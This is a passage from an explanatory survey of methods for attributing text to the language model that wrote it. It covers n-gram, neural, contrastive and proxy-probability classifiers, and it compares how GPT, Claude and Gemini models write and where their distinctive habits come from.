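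*System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Žatuchin, 2026) reports the highest score. Its data were stored answers from GPT-5.2, Grok, Perplexity, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search, to questions about gifts, company reputations and leading brands. Logistic regression on character n-grams named the right system for 97.8% of answers. Output limits had cut off many of Gemini's answers in mid-sentence, which could have identified them, so Žatuchin used only the first 800 characters of every answer. Hiding brand names and other capitalized words barely changed the result. A classifier using 24 statistics on formatting and style, such as the rate of bold text and the average sentence length, scored 95.8% without using any particular word.

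The five systems had not all answered the same questions. Perplexity, for example, had answered no gift questions, so the topic alone could rule it out for any answer about gifts. But the classifier also did well when all the candidates had answered the same type of question. It scored 92.4% on gifts and 100% on leading brands, with three systems in each test.

A more serious weakness appeared when Žatuchin left out one batch of answers during training. A different script had collected this batch, with web search switched on and many prompts asking for sources. The classifier recognized all 120 Perplexity answers in it and none of the 120 from Grok. The batch may also have used a different version of Grok, since the version is missing from the earlier records. Either way, the classifier had learned to recognize Grok's answers under particular conditions, and an accuracy of 97.8% didn't show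 that it would fail under others.

### When to count and what counting misses

Counting is a good choice when labeled text is scarce. Modarres and colleagues reached their 80.1% with about 640 training answers per model. The same logistic regression scored only 66.0% when they replaced the n-grams with embeddings from a ready-made OpenAI model. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a neural network represents a text. An ordinary laptop can usually train a classifier that relies on counts, while training a large neural one normally requires a graphics processor.

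It is also the best choice when someone has to justify the verdict. An analyst can list every phrase that raised or lowered a text's score, and a skeptical reader can check whether the phrases reflect style or just the topic. This advantage is greatest for words and pairs of words. A reader can learn very little from a weight on the letters "ngly", and the combined vote of 90 trees is hard to explain.

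Researchers can also use word counts to find out how two models' writing differs. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained a logistic regression on counts of single words and word fragments, as well as a neural classifier. If the counts alone identify the source, the models differ in how often they use particular words, but if only the neural classifier succeeds, the difference probably lies in patterns the counts don't capture.

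A counting classifier doesn't take meaning into account. It treats "certainly" and "of course" as no more related than "certainly" and "Tuesday", and it ignores any phrase that didn't appear in its training texts. It can't detect whether an answer gives its conclusion first or last unless the order changes the wording. Rewording also makes it perform worse. When McGovern and colleagues used a program to paraphrase machine texts, their classifier's F1 score for detection fell from 0.992 to 0.761.

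Classifiers that use these counts can miss a strong signal even in unaltered text. McGovern and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of a model from the company Cohere from human writing. They measured how often a classifier would rank a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, where guessing gives 0.5. The same type of tree-based classifier scored 0.64 with n-gram counts and 0.94 with features from BERT.

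## Classifiers built on neural networks

A counting classifier receives a fixed list of features and learns only how much weight to give each one. A neural network also learns which features to use, so it can respond to patterns that nobody thought to count. Researchers train these networks to name the source model directly, to place texts by the same model close together, or to estimate how likely each candidate model was to write a text.

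### Training a network to name the model

The network starts by replacing each token with a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises each list to reflect the surrounding tokens, so "sure" ends up with different numbers in "Sure! Here's a recipe" and "I'm not sure". Sun and colleagues average the final lists over the whole text to get a single embedding, h. An output layer uses it to compute a score for each candidate model k:

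sₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ.

Here wₖ holds one weight for each number in h, the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and bₖ is a constant. The same formula as in logistic regression turns the scores into probabilities. The output layer is a logistic regression whose inputs are the numbers in h instead of word counts.

During training, each text incurs a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the model that wrote the text. The penalty is 0.11 if p is 90% and 2.30 if p is 10%. To reduce the average penalty, training adjusts both the output layer and the earlier layers that produce h. Researchers call this fine-tuning because the earlier layers come from a network that was already trained on a large amount of other text.

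Embeddings can be a poor basis for attribution without fine-tuning. Modarres and colleagues found that ready-made embeddings did worse than word and character counts. Developers usually train embedding models to capture a text's topic, and answers to the same prompt share a topic whichever model wrote them.

Fine-tuning every weight in a large network takes a lot of computing resources. For their largest network, Sun and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which requires fewer. It leaves each table of weights W unchanged and adds a correction BA, the product of two much smaller tables. If W has 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, it contains 12.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the rank they used, B and A together contain only about 115,000.

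This classifier told apart GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 with 97.1% accuracy. Sun and colleagues collected the answers between November 2024 and February 2025. The companies have since replaced all five models, but the same classifier design also does well on newer ones. Ko and colleagues' experiments of October 2026 include GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok-4.7, Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

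Sun and colleagues repeated the test with older networks in place of LLM2vec, a 2024 method that converts a text-generating language model into an embedding model:

| Network | Five chat models | Four assistant models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo (2018) | 90.8% | 91.0% | 69.8% |
| BERT (2018) | 91.1% | 91.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 92.1% | 92.3% | 80.2% |
| T5 (2020) | 90.5% | 89.8% | 67.9% |
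| LLM2vec (2024) | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Chance | 20% | 25% | 25% |

On the chat models, the older networks made about three times as many errors as LLM2vec, but each was still right at least 90% of the time. Accuracy differed much more between networks on the base models, where BERT scored 66.0% and LLM2vec 87.3%.

Of the older networks, GPT-2 did best on base models' texts. It was trained to predict the next token, as the base models were, which may have helped. But the networks also differ in size and training data, so the table can't show which difference was responsible.

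### Placing texts by the same model together

Contrastive training works on the distances between embeddings. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *OpenTuringBench*, used it to build the attribution system OTBDetector. They trained a network on groups of three texts: an anchor a, another text p by the same model, and a text n from a different source. The penalty for each group is

max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + λ, 0),

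where d is the distance between two embeddings and λ is a margin chosen in advance. Suppose the margin is 0.5. If p is 0.4 from the anchor and n is 0.6 from it, the penalty is 0.3, and training changes the network so as to bring p closer and push n away. If the distances are 0.2 and 0.9, the penalty is zero, because n is already farther away than p by more than the margin.

After training, OTBDetector averages the embeddings of each model's training texts to find the center of that model's group. It attributes a new text to the model with the nearest center.

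Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeTeCtive*, compare each text with many others at once. They measure similarity on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. If S̄ is a text's average similarity to others by the same model, and Sⱼ is its similarity to text j from another source, the penalty is

−ln [ e^(S̄/τ) / (e^(S̄/τ) + Σⱼ e^(Sⱼ/τ)) ].

The constant τ controls how much the most similar texts from other sources dominate the sum. For example, if τ = 0.1, S̄ = 0.8, and two texts from other sources have similarities of 0.5 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.055. Raising the 0.5 to 0.8 increases the penalty to 0.70.

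DeTeCtive applies this penalty at several levels. Training aims to make texts by the same model the most similar, followed by texts by different models from the same company, then texts by models from different companies. Texts by a model and a human should be the least similar. Guo and colleagues expect a company's models to write similarly because they share designs, training methods and data. In their plots of the embeddings, texts from different sources overlapped before training and formed separate clusters afterwards.

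To classify a new text, DeTeCtive finds the most similar texts in a stored collection and assigns the most common label among them. A user can therefore add samples from a new model without retraining the network. Guo and colleagues tested this for detecting machine-written text, but not for identifying which model wrote it. Adding samples raised the average share of human and machine texts classified correctly from 82.6% to 89.6% on new types of writing, but only from 92.2% to 93.0% on new models.

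Contrastive training seemed at first to improve accuracy slightly. On TuringBench, the 20-class benchmark from 2021, DeTeCtive scored 82.75%, about one percentage point more than RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning. La Cava and Tagarelli compared methods on news articles by seven open models and human journalists. DeTeCtive and OTBDetector both had an F1 score of 0.997, while three detectors with ordinary fine-tuning had scores between 0.986 and 0.990.

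These comparisons changed the underlying network as well as the training method. OTBDetector, for instance, used Longformer because many of the articles exceeded BERT's limit of 512 tokens. Ko and colleagues removed this difference by rebuilding the two contrastive methods, OTBDetector and DeTeCtive, and Sun and colleagues' ordinary classifier on the same version of LLM2vec. The contrastive methods then had no advantage on familiar types of text. They each scored 99.5%, and the ordinary classifier scored 99.6%.

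OTBDetector did badly when it had only 1,000 training texts per family, but DeTeCtive scored 96.3% with the same number. Some forms of contrastive training can therefore work with little data. DeTeCtive's penalty uses every text in a training batch and includes an ordinary classification penalty. In Ko and colleagues' version of OTBDetector, each anchor's penalty depends on only the two hardest comparisons in the batch, which may be why it needed more examples.

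### Measuring a text with fixed language models

The most accurate possible method names the candidate with the highest probability Pₖ(x) of producing the text. Language models calculate a probability for every token they might write next, so someone with full access to all the candidates could estimate Pₖ(x) directly. But an investigator rarely knows the prompt, and many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities. Researchers therefore calculate the text's token probabilities with freely available language models, called proxies.

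Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee (2023), in *GPT-who*, used GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, as their proxy. They calculated each token's surprisal,

u = −ln P(token | preceding tokens),

which is 0.69 for a token with a probability of 50% and 4.61 for one with a probability of 1%. They then summarized the surprisals of each text by their mean, their variance and two measures of the change from one token to the next.

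The measures of change add information that the variance doesn't capture. The sequences 1, 5, 1, 5 and 1, 1, 5, 5 both have a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, but the average step between neighboring values is 4 in the first sequence and 1.33 in the second.

GPT-who also records the individual surprisals from the most even and the most uneven stretch of 20 tokens. In total, 44 numbers per text go into a logistic regression. Adding the two stretches raised the average F1 score for telling human news articles from those of each TuringBench generator from 0.65 to 0.88. Venkatraman and colleagues also found that versions of GPT-2 had similar surprisal patterns, which differed from those of the Grover models, so such patterns are more useful for identifying a family than for telling its members apart.

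*Origin Tracing and Detecting of LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the predictions of four proxies: GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and LLaMA. Its system, Sniffer, first converts the token probabilities into word scores, because each proxy splits words differently. For each of the six pairs of proxies, it calculates the share of words that one scores lower than the other, and two correlations between their scores. Adding one overall score from each proxy gives 6 + 12 + 4 = 22 numbers.

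A linear classifier using these numbers identified the source of 86.0% of texts, choosing among GPT-2, LLaMA, ChatGPT, human writers, and a combined class for GPT-J and GPT-Neo. It identified 97% of GPT-2's texts, but only 84% of LLaMA's and 82% of ChatGPT's. Li and colleagues concluded that stronger models are harder to trace. The comparison with ChatGPT is weak evidence for this, because ChatGPT had followed instructions to rewrite or compose a text, while GPT-2 had continued the first ten words of a document.

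In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues used texts from GPT-3.5, whose probabilities OpenAI made available at the time, and added the model as a fifth proxy. Overall accuracy rose from 68.1% to 76.0%. Much of the gain must have come from having another model to compare with the first four, because the share of GPT-3.5's texts that Sniffer correctly identified rose by only 6 percentage points, while the share of LLaMA's rose by 25. The gain therefore does not confirm that a source model is the best proxy for its own texts.

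Proxy statistics measure how predictable a text is, and two models can write equally predictable texts with different words. If a proxy model assigns equal probability to "Certainly" and "Sure" at the start of an answer, the opening word has the same surprisal whether a model always starts with "Certainly" or always starts with "Sure". La Cava and Tagarelli's results fit this explanation. Six methods based on such statistics distinguished human from machine writing with F1 scores above 0.9, but none scored above 0.343 at naming the source.

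One solution is to make the proxy's predictions more like those of each candidate. *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this without any training. It stores each context from a candidate model's texts along with the token that came next. For every position in an unknown text, it looks up similar contexts and mixes the tokens that followed them with the proxy's prediction. If the proxy gives "Certainly" a probability of 5%, but that word followed 45% of the retrieved contexts, an equal mix gives it 25%. With a separate store for each candidate, *kNNProxy* averaged 84% accuracy in closed tests.

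### Adapting a language model to each family

ATLAS, Ko and colleagues' method, trains the proxy to imitate each candidate family. The proxy is Qwen2.5-7B, a freely available language model with about seven billion weights. ATLAS keeps these weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights for each family. One set learns to predict the next token in GPT's texts, another in Claude's, and so on.

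These additions are a form of LoRA. For family k, each adapted table of weights becomes

Wₖ = W + BₖA,

where all families share A and each has its own Bₖ. Each family also has a learned embedding that goes in front of the text. Together, the additions for all five families contain 24.8 million weights, or 0.33% of the model.

The family label determines only which additions learn from a text. The training penalty measures how well those additions predict it and doesn't directly reward telling the families apart. Ko and colleagues chose this approach because an ordinary classifier can rely on any cue that separates the training texts, even one that will disappear in other conditions. A model that has to predict every token can't rely on just one cue.

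To attribute a text, ATLAS runs it through the model once with each family's additions. This gives a log probability ℓₖ,ₜ for each family k and token t. Adding these up and choosing the family with the highest total would be simple, but a few tokens with extreme probabilities could then decide the result. ATLAS instead gives each family a score for each token:

rₖ,ₜ = exp( −(1/T) Σⱼ≠ₖ max(ℓⱼ,ₜ − ℓₖ,ₜ, 0) ).

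The sum runs over the other families, and T is a constant. Another family reduces family k's score only if it gave the token a higher probability than k did. With T = 1, each such family multiplies the score by k's probability divided by its own. For example, if family k gave a token a probability of 10%, and two others gave it 20% and 40%, k's score is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

Because the score always lies between 0 and 1, no single token can raise or lower a family's total by more than one point. Ko and colleagues call this limit clipping. ATLAS calculates the scores for T = 1, 2, 4 and 8, averages them over all tokens and all four values of T, and chooses the family with the highest average. They also call T a temperature, but it is unrelated to the temperature used to generate the text.

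An invented text of three tokens and two families shows the effect:

| Token | Probability from A | Probability from B | A's score, T = 1 | B's score, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 1 |

A predicted the first two tokens much better, but it gave the third almost no chance. Multiplying the probabilities makes the text about 39 times as likely under B as under A, so the simple method would choose B. The average scores are:

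| T | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| 8 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| Average | 0.702 | 0.587 |

ATLAS therefore chooses A. At T = 1, the result is close to a vote in which each token counts once. At larger values of T, the size of each difference matters more, so B is ahead at T = 8. When T is very large, e^(−x/T) is approximately 1 − x/T. The difference between two families' average scores then becomes proportional to the difference between their average log probabilities, so ATLAS gives the same result as the simple method.

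Clipping can help because the adapted models predict each family's writing imperfectly, and an extreme probability may mean only that the training texts contained nothing similar. If the predictions were perfect, a token that A almost never writes would be strong evidence against A, and clipping would only discard information. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, clipping made little difference on familiar versions but added 4.6 percentage points on texts from newer ones.

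ATLAS has to process each text once for every candidate family, whereas a classifier with an output layer processes it once however many candidates there are. The repeated processing is manageable with five families but would be slow with hundreds.

### Near-perfect scores on familiar texts

Ko and colleagues compared ATLAS with nine other methods on 9,985 new MAABench texts. The texts came from the same model versions and types of writing as the training data. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

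The other methods include Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars, StatEnsemble and DA-MTL. The first two were designed to detect machine-written text, and each reduces a text to a single number. StatEnsemble combines eight such statistics. DA-MTL resembles Sun and colleagues' classifier but has an extra output layer for detection, which Ko and colleagues switched off in this test.

| Method | Basis | Accuracy |
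|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Fixed statistics | 44.4% |
| Binoculars | Fixed statistics | 45.6% |
| GPT-who | Fixed statistics | 58.6% |
| StatEnsemble | Fixed statistics | 74.4% |
| Sniffer | Fixed statistics | 76.0% |
| OTBDetector | Contrastive training | 99.5% |
| DeTeCtive | Contrastive training | 99.5% |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier | Output layer | 99.6% |
| DA-MTL | Output layer | 99.6% |
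| ATLAS | One adapted model per family | 99.7% |

Ko and colleagues replaced the original proxies with newer ones, such as Qwen2.5-7B, but the fixed statistics still did poorly, so outdated proxies can't be the main explanation. Sniffer, which uses 22 numbers from four proxies, did better than GPT-who, which uses a longer list from one. Comparing proxies may be more informative than measuring one in greater detail, though Sniffer also had a more flexible classifier in this test.

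The five trained methods' scores are too close to rank with confidence. Before rounding, they run from 99.50% to 99.72%, a difference of about 22 texts out of 9,985. Ko and colleagues trained each method three times from different random starting points. Sun and colleagues' classifier scored 99.69% in its best run, slightly above the 99.68% ATLAS scored in its worst. Someone who had trained each method only once could have ranked these two in the wrong order.

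Scores this high reflect how easy the texts are to tell apart more than how good the methods are. A version of ATLAS built on a much smaller language model, with half a billion weights, still scored 98.3% when trained on 10,000 texts per family. In a different test, *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) reports that a classifier using only TF-IDF word counts identified which of seven models had written a passage 98.7% of the time. A neural network could score only slightly higher on that test.

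A near-perfect score also doesn't show which cues a classifier uses. One classifier might rely on a few phrases that the model often uses, and another on many small patterns throughout the text. Both can score 99.5% while the model keeps using those phrases, but the first will fail if a new version stops. On texts from later versions of the same model families, the five trained methods scored between 70.2% and 84.3%, with ATLAS more than 12 percentage points ahead of the next best.

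Even on familiar texts, a design that does well on one benchmark may do worse on another. When Ko and colleagues tested the methods on OpenTuringBench's seven open models, Sun and colleagues' classifier scored 89.9%, while the other four trained methods all scored about 99.8%. One of those four, DA-MTL, has an attribution layer with almost the same design as Sun and colleagues' classifier, so the gap may come from how the training went.

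## The habits that give each model away

To find out which features of a text a classifier relies on, researchers delete or scramble one kind of feature in every text. They then train a new classifier on the altered texts and measure how much less accurate it is than the original.

The retraining is essential because a classifier trained only on ordinary answers may fail on answers without punctuation just because they are unfamiliar, even if the remaining words still identify the model. After retraining on such answers, it can learn from whatever is left.

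Researchers can delete one kind of cue to test whether a classifier needs it, or delete everything else to test whether that cue is enough to identify the model. A cue can be enough without being needed, because other cues may provide the same evidence.

### Words, letters and formatting

Sun and colleagues ran both kinds of test with their neural classifier:

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four assistant models | Four base models |
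|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Removing punctuation, formatting and extra spaces from the chat models' text lowered the classifier's accuracy by only two percentage points. But formatting alone was often enough to identify the model. Sun and colleagues kept the marks for bold, italics, headers, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks, and replaced all other text with "xxx". The classifier identified the source of 73.1% of the resulting texts. The two-point loss must therefore be small because much of the evidence in the formatting overlaps with the evidence in the words.

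Telling the assistant models to write in plain text lowered classification accuracy to 91.4%, while deleting the formatting afterwards lowered it to 93.8%. The instruction changes the content of the answer as well as its formatting. In one example, ChatGPT recommended five substitutes for Brie in a numbered list, but only two when it had to avoid lists.

The classifier scored 88.9% on answers with their words shuffled, so word counts alone are enough to identify the source of most answers. This result doesn't separate style from content, because an answer that recommends goat cheese contains different words from one that recommends Havarti. The score may also understate how much the words reveal, because the classifier's underlying network learned from text in its normal order and may process scrambled text poorly.

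Shuffling the letters removed most of the evidence, and accuracy fell to 39.1%, still nearly twice the chance level. Letter frequencies are similar across the models, so they can't explain much of the remaining accuracy. Some of it may come from text length, which shuffling doesn't change.

### Phrases and layout in the chat models of 2024

The habits of these older models are now mainly useful as examples of what a classifier can learn.

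The easiest habits to notice were in the models' opening words. ChatGPT often began with "Certainly!" or "Below is", while Claude usually referred to the request with a phrase such as "According to the text". These differences explain how a classifier could identify the source of about half the answers from the first token alone. Accuracy rose as the classifier saw more of each answer and began to level off after about 256 tokens.

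The phrases with the largest weights in the word-counting classifier included "such as", "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "here", "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Among the smaller assistant models, "such as" was typical of Llama, while "let me" and "know if" were typical of Gemma, probably from closing offers of further help. Whether a phrase is characteristic of a model therefore depends on the other candidates, since "such as" pointed to ChatGPT in one set and to Llama in the other.

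The models differed even in how often they used the most common words. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models. Its terse style may be one reason, since a list entry like "2 boxes orange-flavored Jello" needs no articles.

The models also formatted their answers differently. ChatGPT tended to put headers above its answers and bold the key point of each list item, while Claude often used no bold text or headers. Google's Gemini used more italics than the other chat models, and Gemma, also from Google, used more than the other smaller models.

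Sun and colleagues showed ChatGPT 35 pairs of answers by ChatGPT and Claude, with the names hidden, and asked it to summarize the broader differences between the two writers. It described its own answers as detailed and descriptive, and Claude's as concise and direct. Claude, Grok and Gemini gave similar descriptions when given the same task. Such differences in content may help explain why classifiers still did well on paraphrased and translated answers.

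### Newer models and four types of feature

In October 2026, Modarres and colleagues repeated this kind of test on models from eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. They removed cues from the original text (T0) in three cumulative steps. For T1, they cut words from both ends of each answer, 15 from each end if it had more than 50 words. For T2, they removed the formatting. For T3, they removed punctuation, symbols and emojis and put everything in lowercase.

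They trained a separate logistic regression on each of four types of feature. Behavioral features measure length, layout, punctuation and repetition. Stylometric features measure vocabulary and grammar, lexical features are word and character n-grams, and semantic features are embeddings from a ready-made OpenAI model. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Features | T0: full text | T1: ends removed | T2: formatting also removed | T3: punctuation and capitals also removed |
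|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 52.4% | 48.8% | 41.9% | 25.6% |
| Stylometric | 60.7% | 58.9% | 56.3% | 49.6% |
| Lexical | 80.1% | 76.3% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| Semantic | 66.0% | 60.8% | 56.2% | 50.9% |
| All four combined | 81.4% | 76.1% | 71.9% | 67.0% |

Removing the beginning and end of each answer lowered the lexical classifier's score by less than four points. An opening such as "Certainly!" can be strong evidence of which model wrote an answer, but the rest of the answer usually contains enough evidence to identify the model without it.

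The behavioral features lost the most accuracy, since many of them count headings, list markers and punctuation marks that no longer exist at T3. The remaining features mostly measure length and repetition, and they were still about twice as accurate as guessing.

The fall in the semantic row is more surprising. The last step keeps every word in place and barely changes the meaning, yet the semantic classifier's score fell by more than five points. Embeddings designed to capture meaning must therefore also reflect punctuation and capitals, so a high score from embeddings doesn't prove that two models differ in what they say.

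Word and character n-grams remained the best single feature type at every step. Accuracy with them fell by 12 points between T0 and T3, whereas Sun and colleagues' classifier lost only two points on the chat models when they removed punctuation and formatting. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the cropped ends and the larger candidate set. Modarres and colleagues also had only about 640 training answers per model, compared with Sun and colleagues' 10,000, so their classifier had fewer examples from which to learn other cues that could replace the missing ones.

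### Subtracting the average answer

Most of what an embedding records about an answer is its topic, which depends on the prompt. Modarres and colleagues removed this shared part by averaging the embeddings of all eight models' answers to a prompt and subtracting the average from each one:

e′ = e − ē,

where e is the embedding of one answer and ē is the average for its prompt. They call the result a prompt-neutralized embedding.

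An invented example with a single number per answer shows why this helps:

| | Cooking question | Politics question |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 11 | 3 |
| Model B | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 10 | 2 |
| A after subtraction | +1 | +1 |
| B after subtraction | −1 | −1 |

Before the subtraction, no single threshold separates A from B, because the numbers differ much more between topics than between models. After it, any positive number means that A wrote the text.

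With real answers, subtracting the average raised the accuracy of the embeddings from 66.0% to 83.8% on full text, and from 50.9% to 69.4% at T3. Both results are slightly better than those from n-grams. The original embeddings therefore contained much more evidence about the source than the classifier had used.

An investigator with a single text normally can't use this method, because it requires the prompt and every candidate's answer to it. Modarres and colleagues use it only to show how much the topic obscures the differences between models.

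### How GPT, Claude and Gemini wrote in late 2026

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had general-purpose models name the model that wrote a text and list their reasons. This produced descriptions that a reader would recognize, which counting features doesn't do. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces that 34 models from 11 laboratories wrote from the same prompts.

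Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right laboratory for more than 97% of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also described each laboratory's writing in similar terms:

| | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Short quotable maxims, clipped dialogue, one-line paragraphs | Recurring motifs, quiet endings, clauses joined by repeated "and" | Stacked adjectives, dense sensory detail |
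| News | Cautious claims, open mention of missing evidence | Polished quotations, often at the end | Invented sources and quotations, stock names |
| Opinion pieces | Maxims, balanced contrasts | Accurate real-world detail, fair treatment of opposing views | Intensifiers, clichés |
| Punctuation | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last item in a list | Spaces around dashes | A mix of curly and straight quotation marks |

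Desai and colleagues built these profiles by having Claude Opus 5.5 group the stated reasons into traits. It then labeled each reason without seeing which model gave it or which laboratory it was about. The profiles include a trait only if a model cited it for at least a quarter of a laboratory's texts of one type, and much more often than for any other laboratory's texts.

The profiles are still summaries of explanations, and a model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on its answer. In the experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave misleading explanations. They attributed nearly every text to OpenAI or Anthropic, and they found the supposed traits of GPT more often in other laboratories' texts than in GPT's own.

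Desai and colleagues therefore checked the differences by measuring the frequencies of the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. They put these on a common scale and defined the distance between two models as the average difference across all features, a method known as Burrows' Delta. In stories, news and opinion pieces alike, every GPT, Claude and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own laboratory. This confirms that the three laboratories' models have distinct styles, but it can't confirm a trait such as the dry wit attributed to Claude in the explanations.

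The profiles can't show how habits have changed since 2024 either. Sun and colleagues studied answers to chat requests, so "Certainly!" may be missing from the 2026 profiles only because news articles don't open that way.

### Where the habits come from

Training data is an obvious source of these habits, because a language model learns to imitate the text it is trained on. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* reports that a neural classifier identified which of six base models had written a text 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Some of the most useful cues looked like leftovers from web pages and from how developers had cleaned them. They included "Tags" for Llama 2, a word that often follows the text of a web page, and "XXXX" for the Japanese model Sarashina2, a string that often replaces private email addresses and phone numbers. Such leftovers may explain why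 removing punctuation and symbols lowered the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' classifier by 12 points on base models, even though these models rarely format their text.

To find out whether anything besides the data matters, Suzuki and colleagues trained their own small models on the same 100 billion tokens. In each test, a classifier had to tell apart three models that differed in only one respect, with a chance level of 33.3%:

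| Difference between the three models | Word counts | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion weights) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Random seed | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Weight decay | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Starting weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

The learning rate controls how much the weights change at each step of training, and weight decay pulls them toward zero. The random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data, so two models trained with different seeds can develop different habits even if the data and other settings are the same. When only the seed differed, a classifier based on word counts did almost as well as the neural classifier, so most of the detectable difference was in how often the models used particular words. Models of different sizes differed more in patterns that word counts miss.

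These effects are weak. Even with a million training texts per model, the neural classifier misidentified the model's size 44% of the time. The effects of the starting weights and data order also faded when Suzuki and colleagues extended the training to a trillion tokens.

A model may keep a trace of its starting weights after training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a statistical test could match trained models to their own random starting weights, and that models with different starting weights remained different even when trained on the same data in the same order. But the test compares models directly, so it doesn't show that anyone could find this trace in a single text.

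Post-training gives models new habits. Base models often began their texts with the same few words, such as "the" and "and", and their formatting did little to help a classifier identify them. The post-trained versions had distinctive openings and layouts, and a classifier using only formatting identified the source of 77.7% of their texts. A classifier could also tell text by the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from text by its post-trained version with 96.8% accuracy.

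It is less clear that post-training generally makes models easier to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier did better on the four post-trained models than on their base versions, but the two groups differed in sampling settings as well as prompts. The post-trained models always chose the most likely token, while the base models chose partly at random, with a penalty for repeating words that directly changes how often words occur. Most of the gap also comes from one pair, Llama and Qwen, where accuracy rose from 81.7% for the base versions to 97.8% for the post-trained ones. No other pair improved by more than 1.6 points. Post-training can even make models more alike, as when developers train two of them on answers from the same third model.

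Sun and colleagues' test on Llama showed that sampling settings leave very little trace in a model's text. This is because the settings change how often the model picks less likely words, but not which words are most likely.

For example, suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model begins 60% of its answers with "Certainly", 30% with "Sure" and 10% with "Here". Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The model then uses the three openings 69%, 26% and 5% of the time. From the first word alone, even the best possible method could identify the temperature correctly only 54.5% of the time, compared with 75% for identifying the model in the earlier example of two models with opposite preferences.

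### How models can be both alike and distinguishable

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give very similar answers. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Some shared whole phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote when describing a set of phone cases.

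These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good answers to the same request would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues report similarities between 0.1 and 0.2 for randomly paired answers, which usually respond to different requests. They acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a stricter comparison, pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same request. Some convergence remains, because Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

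The models do converge on some ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the models probably agreed less on other topics.

Models' answers can differ considerably even when their average similarity is high. The embeddings in these studies have a length of 1. If the answers to a request have an average similarity of 0.75, their average embedding has a squared length of about 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 is the average squared distance of an answer from that average. A typical answer is therefore about √0.25 = 0.5 away from it, or half the length of an embedding. A classifier can identify the models if each one tends to differ from the average in its own direction.

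Modarres and colleagues found that models do differ in this way. They used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues and took half of their prompts from the same collection. They divided these prompts into two sets and tested a classifier on each set after training it on all their other prompts. It picked the right model out of eight for 84.2% of answers in one set and 81.4% in the other. A classifier could therefore usually tell the models apart even on the kind of prompts that had revealed convergence.

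Models can also share one feature of style while differing in most others. Desai and colleagues cite research showing that recent models from several laboratories write similarly dense prose, packing a lot of information into few words. When they used six measures of density to predict each of their word and punctuation features, the measures explained only 6% to 8% of the variation on average.

In 132 of the 750 answers giving metaphors for time, the model offered several instead of choosing one. Most of these answers came from five of the 15 models, so offering several metaphors was a clue to which model wrote the answer, even when one of them was a river.

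## Related models, later versions and models trained on another's text

Classifiers identify the source of a text most easily when every candidate model comes from a different developer. Related models share training data and methods, so their texts differ less. A new version of a model can lose the writing patterns that a classifier learned from earlier versions, and a model trained on another model's text can pick up that model's patterns.

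### Sizes and versions within a family

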